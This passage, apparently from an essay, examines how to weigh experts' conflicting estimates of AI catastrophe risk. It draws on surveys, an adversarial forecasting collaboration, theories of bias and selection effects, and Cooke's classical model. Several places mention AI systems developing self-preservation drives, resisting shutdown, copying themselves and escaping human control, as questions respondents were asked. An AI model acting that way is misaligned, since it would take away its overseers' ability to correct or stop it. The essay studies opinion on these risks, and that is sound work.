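Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety concepts were the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values), scalable oversight (how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should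 pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field writes in the abstract that 21% had "heard of" it, which understates how many recognized the term. In the results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the remaining 16% knew at least a little about it. Good knowledge of the alignment problem was claimed by 47%, of scalable oversight by 23%, and of coherent extrapolated volition by 8%.

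Field also asked how much respondents agreed with nine statements, most of them common objections to worrying about AI. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Other statements showed a similar pattern. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

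Field suggests from these results that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Field calls the correlation strong in the paper's conclusion, but −0.23 is weak by most standards, and differences in familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

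The seven safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. Suppose that 87 people answered, the number who reached the last third of the survey, and that the safety researchers rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale. Suppose also that familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the other 80. If the familiarity ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which fits the percentages above, the whole sample would still show a correlation of about −0.16. The survey would then mostly show that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI.

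Field tested the effect of information by randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings. One was an essay by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on why advanced AI might do what we ask instead of what we want. Another was Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of other technologies. A third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of AI in the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction, served as the baseline.

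Respondents rated the same nine statements again afterward. They were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four readings had similar effects. The readings took less than five minutes, and few people revise a view of the future in that time, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that skeptics are skeptical only because they have never met arguments like those in Russell's essay. One respondent complained that the author extrapolated naively from a few data points, which is a disagreement with the argument rather than a gap in knowledge.

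The concerned respondents did worse on the machine-learning half of the test, where the harder items were empirical risk minimization and Markov random fields, both standard topics in statistical learning. A skeptic could therefore use the same questionnaire to argue that people worry about AI because they don't know enough about how it works. But this difference was also small, and a person can presumably judge the danger without knowing what a Markov random field is. A skeptic might say the same about coherent extrapolated volition.

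### What the correlation can show

Even a strong correlation wouldn't tell us whether ignorance leads to skepticism. Imagine 1,000 researchers, half of them concerned and half skeptical. Suppose that 30% of the concerned ones read the safety literature, because the subject matters to them, while only 10% of the skeptics bother, and nobody who reads it changes their mind. The result is:

| | Concerned | Skeptical |
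|---|---|---|
| Have read the literature | 150 | 50 |
| Have not read it | 350 | 450 |

Of those who read the literature, 75% are concerned, compared with 44% of those who don't. The correlation between reading and concern is 0.25, about the same as Field found, even though the literature persuaded nobody.

Suppose instead that 200 researchers read the literature by chance, and that reading it raises the share who are concerned from 44% to 75%. This gives the same table. In this second story, the skeptics are uninformed, and an aggregator has some reason to discount them. In the first, their ignorance results from their opinion. A single survey of opinions and reading can't distinguish between the two stories, and both could be partly true.

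Some evidence suggests that concern leads people to seek out material on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, taken before the event began. The median probability given for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The questions differed slightly and two years of rapid progress separated the surveys, but the gap probably comes largely from who chose to attend.

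Skeptics are less likely to know the vocabulary of AI risk because of its origins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "instrumental convergence" and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition". Both were already worried about advanced AI, and their terms spread first among people who shared that worry.

Suppose someone gave atheists and churchgoers a test of theological vocabulary, with terms like transubstantiation, prenevient grace and the hypostatic union. The churchgoers would probably do better, so the scores would correlate with belief in God. But we wouldn't conclude that atheists disbelieve because they haven't learned these words. The terms describe ideas that matter mostly to people who already accept the religion, so others have little reason to study them.

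But an atheist who had never met any argument for God's existence would be uninformed in a way that matters, and some terms in the AI survey are closer to such an argument than to transubstantiation. Instrumental convergence is a premise in one of the main arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous, so a skeptic who has never considered it may be missing something. The correlation of −0.23 concerns this term, which counts in Field's favor. Coherent extrapolated volition, by contrast, is a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, and someone who thinks such an AI unlikely doesn't need an opinion about it.

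Only 21% of respondents claimed good knowledge of instrumental convergence, but Field found that 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Many respondents evidently accepted something close to the idea without knowing the term.

A fairer test would describe each idea in ordinary words and ask what follows from it. It would cover the best arguments on both sides, so skeptics would have to explain why a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, and concerned researchers would have to explain why past predictions of technological disaster have usually failed. The test would also cover facts that neither side disputes, such as how developers train current systems and what happened in particular experiments. Test-takers would answer questions that have right answers instead of rating their own knowledge,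 since some people claim to know terms they have only seen.

The two camps should write the test together, before anyone sees the scores. They might still disagree about how many points each part deserves. A skeptic who thinks history is the best guide to the future would want more questions about history, and a concerned researcher would want more about the goals of AI systems. This is a milder form of the problem of weights, because a test-taker who did well on every part would be informed by either side's standard. An aggregator could use such a test to rule out people who failed every part, without presupposing how large the risk is.

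### Researchers who had thought more about the risk

AI Impacts used a measure of engagement that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9% to extinction or similar disempowerment, while those who had given it little or very little thought gave 5%.

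The paper also reports a much larger difference, but the table it comes from probably contains a mistake. In that table, 71% of those who had thought more gave a probability above 10% to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The median of the first group would then have to be above 10%, but the next table gives a median of 5% for both groups. The 71% and 34% also don't fit the result for the whole sample, in which 38% gave 10% or more. The medians of 9% and 5% are therefore safer to use.

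Grace and colleagues don't claim that thinking caused the higher estimates. They write that more thought presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about a subject a lot because it worries them. The table of 1,000 researchers has the same ambiguity. In the journal version, they add that only 10.3% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts, which they take as evidence that the sample wasn't full of people with a cause to promote. An aggregator who counted only those respondents as informed would exclude about 90% of the experts.

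The numbers also don't fit well with the idea that ignorance produces very low estimates. The researchers who had thought least gave 5%, more than ten times the 0.38% that superforecasters gave to extinction after months of discussion. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers' question included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. But the lowest estimates still didn't come from the people who had thought least.

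Researchers were more concerned in a more recent wave of the survey. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About 10% of those invited responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. The median estimate for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%.

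The doubling of the median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. Across the three versions of the extinction question, about 47% of answers in 2023 were 10% or higher, and Portfolio gives 51% for the later wave. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers may have become better informed, but they had also seen another year of progress in AI, and different people answered each time.

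### Eight weeks of shared reading

A better way to test the charge is to give skeptics the information and see whether they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did roughly this in April and May 2023 in an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants were chosen for their opposing views, with 11 in each camp. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

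Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, though many of the concerned participants had presumably studied the subject for years. The institute also asked all participants to look for *cruxes*, short-term questions whose answers would most change their minds about the long-term risk.

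At the start of the project, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard in the project.

The gap narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but a skeptic's move from 0.10% to 0.12% hardly affects that measure. In odds, the concerned group began about 333 times as high as the skeptics and ended about 208 times as high, a narrowing of only 8% on a logarithmic scale. On either measure, most of the movement came from the concerned group, which one would not expect if the skeptics had been the ones lacking information.

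The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that the participants had engaged and had understood each other. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well. However, a reader who commented on the published summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's case left out that group's first point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

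The disagreement didn't seem to come from different beliefs about how capable AI would become, either. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while skeptics wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behavior.

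One of the strongest cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could do things like copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Yet the participants expected that learning the answer to such a question would close the gap by only about 5%.

Some of the disagreement was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction, the median estimates were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. On average, the skeptics expected the harm much later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. An aggregator who discounts these skeptics for not taking AI seriously would be discounting people who, over a thousand years and under this broader definition, consider a terrible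 outcome almost as likely as the concerned group does.

The project shows that a person can know the arguments well and still put the risk by 2100 at about one in a thousand, but not how common such people are. The institute recruited skeptics who already disagreed strongly, and some of them had probably heard the arguments before. Superforecasters the arguments had already persuaded would not have been eligible as skeptics. If most other skeptics know less, information might change more of their minds than it did here.

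A concerned researcher can also say that 80 hours is too short, and Alexander made a similar complaint about the tournament. This objection is reasonable if the researcher can say in advance how much study would be enough and which skeptics have done it. Otherwise, the researcher can always say that a skeptic needs to study more or has misread something. "Informed" then means "persuaded", and discounting the uninformed is the same as discounting people for their answer.

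One commenter on the summary drew the opposite conclusion, writing that if a complicated argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction, that is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. This is also too quick, because it assumes that a good record on short-range questions carries over to questions about the end of the century. Someone who thinks that AI will break with historical patterns will doubt that.

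An aggregator worried about ignorance could give forecasters the relevant material and pool only the estimates they make afterward. This is fairer than guessing who is uninformed, and it would correct anyone who was only missing a fact. In the 2023 project, this method leaves the skeptics at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%. Weighting the groups equally gives about 10%, and increasing the concerned group's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the pooled estimate from 2.1% to 18%.

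## The charge that concerned researchers are biased

Skeptics usually complain that something other than the evidence has pushed up concerned researchers' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Few say that these researchers don't know the arguments, since many of the researchers wrote them. If the skeptics are right, an aggregator has a reason to lower the 20% that the concerned group still gave after eight weeks of argument, or to give it less weight.

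People who call these researchers biased may mean that they engage in motivated reasoning, judging arguments by whether the conclusion is welcome. Others may mean that the researchers' income and standing depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Still others may mean a selection effect, in which the people who go to work on the danger are those who already believed in it. This can distort the group's average opinion even if every member reasons perfectly and has nothing to gain.

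### Motivated reasoning

People can have motives for believing that AI may cause human extinction. A person who gave up a better-paid career to work on AI safety would have to admit, if the risk were one in ten thousand, that the sacrifice did little good. The belief can also make ordinary office work feel like part of an effort to save the world. Skeptics have motives of their own. A researcher who has spent thirty years building AI systems won't enjoy the thought that those systems may kill people, and almost anyone would prefer to believe that their children will be safe.

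Philosophy of religion offers some evidence that such commitments affect even people who evaluate arguments for a living. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites experiments in which theists responded more favorably to arguments for God's existence, and atheists to arguments against it. This doesn't prove that either side reasoned badly, since someone with good grounds for a conclusion can reasonably suspect a mistake in an argument against it. A concerned researcher who quickly finds flaws in LeCun's arguments may be doing the same, but an observer who sees only the researcher's verdicts can't tell whether they come from knowledge or motivated reasoning.

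Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people say by attributing biases to them, and asks how often this makes it rational to keep a belief that others dispute. As his title suggests, anyone who debunks other people should expect to be debunked too.

### Money, jobs and status

Some people discussing the tournament's results online thought AI safety workers had a strong reason to exaggerate the risk, because their jobs and standing depend on it being high. Others doubted this, because hardly anyone would choose the career to get rich. The two sides may have been thinking of different stages of a career. Low pay is a reason to doubt that people go into AI safety for the money, but once they are in, they have a salary, colleagues and a reputation, and might lose all of these by saying publicly that the danger is negligible.

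AI companies give their employees the opposite incentive, to play down the risk, since profits depend partly on the public and governments regarding the products as safe. LeCun led AI research at Meta for years while arguing that fears of extinction were misplaced, and Yampolskiy has written books about the danger. We can't tell from these facts which man is right. Industry pay may not always push estimates of the risk down, because a company that calls its next system dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may appeal to investors.

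An incentive can explain almost any estimate after the fact. The same argument would work against specialists in nuclear war or climate change, and the opposite argument would work against anyone the industry pays. The charge is testable only when it implies a difference in estimates. If industry pay lowered estimates, company researchers should give lower figures than university researchers who know as much, and people should raise their estimates after leaving the industry. Pay doesn't easily explain the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, since most of them make their living from AI and would presumably be hurt by public alarm about it.

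Superforecasters usually have no stake in either side's success, but their training may have given them a habit that distorts long-range estimates. Forecasting contests tend to ask whether something will happen in the next few months, and for dramatic events the answer is usually no, so a forecaster who leans toward predicting no change will do well. If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening in any given year and a forecaster calls it zero, the error worsens their score by an average of only one millionth of a point per question on a common scoring rule, which takes the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, however, the same yearly chance adds up to about 7.5%.

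There is some evidence of an error in this direction. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament questions that had resolved, it found that participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts. Both camps can accept this finding, because the scores are a matter of record. But someone can underestimate test scores and still be right about extinction. The skeptics' low estimates in the 2023 project didn't seem to depend on doubts about how capable AI would become.

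### Kelly's account of bias

To call someone biased is to say that they keep missing some standard, which requires a view about where the standard lies. In *Bias* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly builds a general theory of bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) applies this to judges. A judge misled by faulty evidence isn't biased if the mistakes follow no pattern, but one who thinks that defendants of a particular race are probably guilty will keep going wrong in the same direction.

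On this theory, you can't tell whether a group's estimates of AI risk are systematically too high without a view on how high the risk is, which is the question in dispute. Similarly, you can't tell that a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy without some idea of the true weight. Kelly calls this the perspectival character of bias attributions, meaning that your views on a topic limit whom you can consistently call biased about it. He concludes that we are often rationally required to regard people who disagree with us as biased, even if we know nothing about why they believe what they do.

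Suppose you think the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 20%. You meet someone who assigns very low probabilities to such a catastrophe, to AI systems resisting shutdown and to people losing control of them. If your views are correct, this person errs in the same direction each time, so they are biased on Kelly's account. You can conclude this without knowing where they work or what they hope for, and they can reason the same way about you.

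The book opens with a milder example, reprinted in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Plato thought philosophers were the people most likely to have true courage. Kelly remarks that this answer seems suspicious as well as implausible, because it's what we'd expect a philosopher, and nobody else, to say. The two impressions are probably connected. A soldier who named soldiers would have just as much of a stake in the answer, but few people would accuse him of bias, because they think he may well be right.

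Several philosophers have objected to the theory. One reviewer, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that it counts too many errors as biases. People once believed that the sun goes around the earth because their evidence pointed that way, so they were wrong but not biased. The reviewer suggests that the real norm for belief is to fit the evidence, and that a careful person can do this and still be wrong.

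The review also describes a hypothetical basketball referee who always penalizes the attacker in a certain kind of collision where the defender is at fault. He makes this mistake equally often against both teams. Under Kelly's theory he is biased, because his errors are systematic, but he seems merely incompetent.

Kelly answers such cases by saying that he is offering an *explication*, a refinement of the ordinary concept that may depart from usage in marginal cases. He also distinguishes the critical sense of "bias" from a neutral one, in which a coin can be biased without anyone having done wrong. He relies on the neutral sense when he answers counterexamples, but Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) denies that there is one. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies that not every neutral use of the word is a misuse. It also acknowledges, in answer to Daniel Greco, that the credibility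 of some of Kelly's claims depends on further empirical research.

How an aggregator should use a forecast depends on whether its error is steady or scattered. A scale that always reads two kilos heavy is as useful as an accurate one if you know about the two kilos. If it reads two kilos heavy on some days and two kilos light on others, no single correction will fix it. So if concerned researchers overestimate the risk by a steady amount, an aggregator should correct their figures rather than ignore them.

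The reviewer's alternative norm would also change what counts as evidence of bias. If bias means failing to fit your beliefs to the evidence, a very low estimate of the risk doesn't prove bias, and a critic has to show how the skeptic mishandled the evidence. Kelly connects many biases with a failure to treat like cases alike. An aggregator can sometimes check for this failure without knowing how large the risk is. A skeptic would be applying two standards if they demanded demonstrations of dangerous behavior but accepted without any demonstration that society would adapt in time. So would a concerned researcher who trusted long theoretical arguments for catastrophe and dismissed equally long ones against it.

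This check works only if the two camps agree on which cases are alike. A skeptic may see AI as one more technology that people feared too much, and a concerned researcher may answer that no earlier technology could make plans.

When neither side can give an independent reason for calling the other biased, it seems that both should become less confident. Kelly thinks it may matter who is in fact unbiased. According to *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024), a paper on this part of Kelly's book, he holds that an unbiased person can rely on that fact to conclude that the opponent is biased, partly on the grounds that some question-begging reasoning is permissible. Christensen's Independence principle counts against Kelly's view.

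The Notre Dame reviewer answers Kelly with a story about a man called Truenorth, who has an inherited and reliable sense of direction but no evidence that he has it. People blindfold him, spin him around and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times in a row, but nobody tells him. The reviewer argues that Truenorth is reliable but no more rational in believing that he is pointing north than a person who makes a lucky guess.

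Kelly's view could be right about individuals and still be of little use to an aggregator. If an estimate is meant to inform both camps, both must be able to check the reasons for its weights, and they can't check a forecaster's claim to be unbiased. Even the forecaster may be unable to check it. Kelly argues that introspection can't reliably detect our own biases, and discusses the *bias blind spot*, our tendency to notice other people's biases and miss our own.

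He also speculates that in such matters "the rich get richer". Someone whose views on a topic are accurate will probably judge sources well, learn more from them and get better at judging them, while someone who starts with a bias will tend to trust the wrong people and get worse. The two aggregators who started at 80% and 20% were in this position, and drifted apart as they repeatedly pooled the same verdicts. One of them may have been moving toward the truth, but they could not have learned which one from the procedure.

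### The paradox of expert opinion

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a 2021 online essay, claims that the best-informed opinions tend to be the ones that selection has distorted most. String theorists know more about string theory than anyone else, but people who think the theory is hopeless rarely become string theorists. According to the essay, this would happen even if all experts were perfectly rational and shared the same values and starting beliefs. People would only need to come across different evidence, choose a field by how valuable its answers seem, and find those answers more valuable if they accept the field's premises.

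A small calculation supports this. Suppose 1,000 rational people each think there is a 50% chance that some danger is serious. Each sees one piece of evidence, which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. Those whose evidence points to danger raise their estimate to 60%, and the rest lower theirs to 40%. Half of the first group and one in twenty of the second go to work on the danger.

If the danger isn't serious, about 400 people have misleading evidence. Of these, 200 join the field, along with 30 of the other 600, so 87% of its members think the danger is probably serious. If the danger is serious, 300 members think so and 20 don't, so the figure is 94%. The majority is therefore nearly the same size in both cases. When a member of the field tells you that the danger is probably serious, your odds that it is should rise by only about 8%. The same answer from a random member of the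 original 1,000 should raise them by 50%.

If someone in the field says the danger probably isn't serious, your odds that it is serious should fall by about half, compared with a third if a random person says so. On this reasoning, an aggregator should listen closely to skeptics who work on AI safety and to worried people in groups that tend to attract skeptics. McCluskey may be an example of the latter among the superforecasters.

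One commenter on the essay cited Aumann's agreement theorem to object that evidential luck can't persist among rational people who know that everyone else is rational. Roughly, the theorem is that such people can't disagree if they started with the same beliefs and know each other's current ones. The author replied that this would require them to tell each other every belief faster than new evidence arrives. In the example above, 1,000 people who pooled their evidence would almost certainly find the truth. The tournament's participants spent months trying to do something similar and still disagreed widely, so their disagreement probably didn't come only from evidence that one side hadn't heard.

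Another commenter thought the essay's examples were bad, arguing that string theory is meaningful as mathematics whether or not it describes our world, and that physicists tend to agree once good evidence is available. The essay also says that defenders of homeopathy would sound more technically literate than a skeptic in a debate, but the commenter pointed out that the theoretical case against homeopathy needs no special expertise. The author answered that the effect doesn't depend on whether a field's premises are reasonable, since a survey of string theorists will lean toward string theory either way. A third commenter was reminded of "reference class tennis", in which people argue back and forth over which group to consult. Something like this happens when skeptics cite superforecasters and concerned people cite safety researchers.

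The essay also warns about identifying experts by outward signs, such as citations or a confident, professional manner. Researchers who know that these signs bring influence will cultivate them, so the signs are likely to exaggerate expertise most in the people who score highest on them. If aggregators weighted forecasters by their publications on AI risk, anyone in either camp who wanted to move the estimate would have a reason to publish more.

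### Philosophers of religion

The essay's main figures come from the PhilPapers surveys, which ask professional philosophers for their views on standard questions. According to the essay, 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean toward theism, compared with 16% of all respondents.

The survey results show a gap of about that size. In the 2009 survey, 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, according to both the blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) and De Cruz, who puts the figure for other philosophers at 11.6%. Only 47 of that survey's 931 respondents specialized in religion. The essay's 16% seems to come from a wider count of 1,803 philosophers with doctorates, of whom 295 were theists or leaned that way. In the 2020 survey, 69.5% of philosophers of religion were theists, according to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, compared with 18.9% of all respondents. De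 Cruz also cites two larger samples of specialists, in which 73.1% of 271 and 60.5% of 119 were theists.

These figures don't show whether believers choose the subject or whether studying it makes people believe. In 2018 De Cruz published a survey of 139 philosophers of religion, 85 of them theists. Asked why they had chosen the field, 43.9% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience, a third mentioned philosophical interest, and 7.2% said they wanted to defend or spread their views. Seventeen had gone from belief to nonbelief, and thirteen the other way.

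On these totals, selection rather than study seems to explain the theist majority. But people who entered the field as nonbelievers were more likely to change their minds, and the totals don't show this because most respondents began as believers. Of the 85 theists, 11 were former atheists or agnostics, while 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics were former believers. So 12 of about 86 initial believers (14%) lost their faith, while 11 of about 32 initial nonbelievers (34%) became theists.

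Even the rates are hard to interpret. Some people may have become philosophers of religion because they had converted, and others may have left the field when they lost their faith. Many of those who stopped believing did so as undergraduates, before they specialized. De Cruz also warns that people may not recognize or admit everything that influenced them.

People who enter a field may change their minds because of the people around them rather than the arguments. De Cruz recalls the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Most of those at Harvard rejected it, though the evidence was probably the same in both places.

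*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that selection affects the rest of the profession too. If undergraduates find philosophy hostile to religion, believers will tend to leave and atheists to stay, making the next generation of teachers even more secular. On that view, neither the 16% nor the 70% is a neutral baseline.

The same may be true of the groups that people contrast with AI safety researchers. Someone who was convinced early on that AI would kill everyone probably wouldn't have chosen a career in making it more capable. A superforecaster who came to believe this might stop forecasting elections and go to work on AI safety, which would lower the average risk estimate among those who remained.

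### How large the correction should be

The clearest sign of selection in the tournament is that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Both camps can accept these numbers. They show that the experts and superforecasters came from different social circles, but not how much this raised the experts' estimates.

If every expert who had attended a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, dropping the attendees would move the experts' median down to what had been the 29th percentile. If the attendees' estimates were no different from the others', the median wouldn't move. The 42% attendance figure covers experts from every field, so it may not apply to the AI experts among them. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found some concern outside these circles, though people who were worried may have been more likely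 to reply.

A worked example makes it easier to see what a correction involves. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom think that the risk of AI catastrophe is 2% and half of whom think it is 20%. The average is 11%. Of those at 2%, 5% go into AI safety, which is 25 people. Of those at 20%, half do, which is 250. The average in the new field is

(25 × 2% + 250 × 20%) / 275 ≈ 18.4%.

Nobody has changed their mind, so the field's average is 7.4 points above the population's only because of who joined. An aggregator who knows the entry rates can correct for this by weighting each entrant by the number of people they represent in the population, which is 20 for those who started at 2% and two for those who started at 20%. This brings the average back to 11%.

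An aggregator who dismissed the field as self-selected and polled only outsiders would make the opposite error. Of the outsiders, 475 put the risk at 2% and 250 put it at 20%, so their average is about 8.2%, which is 2.8 points too low.

Now suppose the entrants study the subject for some years and become more worried. Those who started at 2% now say 10%, and those who started at 20% now say 30%, so the field's average is about 28.2%. If an aggregator weights the entrants as before, the average is 20%. This is roughly what the whole population's average would be if everyone had studied the subject and reacted like the entrants who started with the same opinion.

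A skeptic may object that the entrants learned nothing and merely picked up their colleagues' views, like Cohen's students at Oxford and Harvard. In that case, the later opinions add no information and the corrected estimate should be 11%. Someone who thinks that half of each change was learning would put the two groups' estimates at 6% and 25%, and get a corrected estimate of 15.5%.

| Share of the change that came from learning | Corrected estimate |
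|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| Half | 15.5% |
| None | 11% |

Everyone in this example can agree that people at 20% were ten times as likely to enter the field, and that the field's raw average overstates informed opinion in the population. But the corrected figure may be anywhere from 11% to 20%, depending on whether the arguments people meet in the field are good. A concerned researcher will think they are and a skeptic will think they aren't, so each will choose the correction that moves the estimate toward their own.

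Even the 11% is a neutral starting point only if the original opinions of the two halves were equally good. The people who began at 20% may have done so because they had seen better evidence. If so, some of what looks like selection by opinion is selection by knowledge. Or they may have been swayed by a misleading argument, in which case the average is too high before anyone enters the field.

Researchers could measure some of this by asking students about AI risk before they specialize and again several years later. They would then know the entry rates and how far people's views moved, which nobody can work out from a single survey of people already in the field. To separate learning from influence, they could ask the entrants which evidence changed their minds and show it to people outside the field. If the outsiders' views moved by a similar amount, that would be a reason to count the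 change as learning.

The 2023 project came close to running this test, and its skeptics hardly changed their views. This is evidence against the largest corrections for learning, but it is weaker than it seems because those skeptics were also a selected group.

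## Weighting experts by their record on questions that resolve

People who disagree about AI catastrophe can still agree on who correctly predicted the last election. Past forecasting records are therefore the most promising basis for weights that both camps would accept. But no one has a record on AI catastrophe, so anyone who weights experts this way has to assume that people who are accurate on questions that resolve will also be accurate about AI catastrophe.

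### Goldman's two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other. He calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust those opinions enough to use them to judge the experts. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position, but can find out whether each was at the scene and how well they see.

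Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice could use, one of which is the experts' arguments. A novice usually can't check the technical claims, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman thinks this is some sign of expertise, though quick and smooth replies may only show practice in debating. This evidence probably wouldn't help much with AI risk, where both camps have had years to prepare their replies.

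A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman objects that these experts might be a guru and followers who believe whatever he believes. Once the novice has heard the guru, hearing from any number of such followers adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, if that figure is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. If the guru is right 70% of the time, his opinion favors his claim by 0.7 to 0.3. The follower's agreement multiplies both numbers by 0.8 and leaves the ratio unchanged. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right. The tournament's participants argued in teams for months before giving their final forecasts, so the opinions of its 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts provide less evidence than the same number of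 independent opinions would.

The novice might also consult credentials or look for signs of bias. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits but only 5% of those funded by drug companies. He adds that often both experts have compromising interests. People on both sides of the AI dispute have them too.

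Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Judging whether an expert's past answers were right seems to require the expertise the novice lacks, but Goldman points out that a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. We can recognize, without learning any astronomy, that an astronomer who keeps getting such questions right must know something the rest of us don't.

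A good track record is even stronger evidence of expertise when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. Goldman admits that novices only occasionally have access to track records, and that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look them up. But people with proven records can train or vouch for others.

Whether AI will kill a large part of humanity will also become easy to answer, but only once it has happened or the forecast period has ended. An aggregator who wants to use Goldman's method now has to find questions that resolve sooner and persuade both camps that those questions test the same ability as the question about catastrophe.

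### How Cooke's classical model works

The best-known way to weight experts by their record is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, food poisoning and the melting of ice sheets, and to support decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. As Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, the experts answer the questions the analyst cares about along with a set of *seed questions* from the same field. The answer to a seed question is either already known, though not to the experts, or will soon be known.

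*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. American inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for Salmonella in 2016, and the study's analysts asked 48 experts how many tested positive. The answer was 200. Few specialists would know the exact number, but someone who understands food safety should be able to give a sensible range.

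For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% (Bilkent University course handout, 2018). If the expert's probabilities are accurate, about one of the true answers to 20 seed questions should fall in the lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest.

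The analyst then calculates two scores. The *calibration score* measures how well the expert's ranges fit the true answers. Let p₁ to p₄ be the four probabilities and s₁ to s₄ the shares of true answers that actually fell in each interval. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

D is 0 if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and grows as the difference between them increases. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would get a D at least this large by bad luck. A score near 0 means luck is a poor explanation of the expert's errors.

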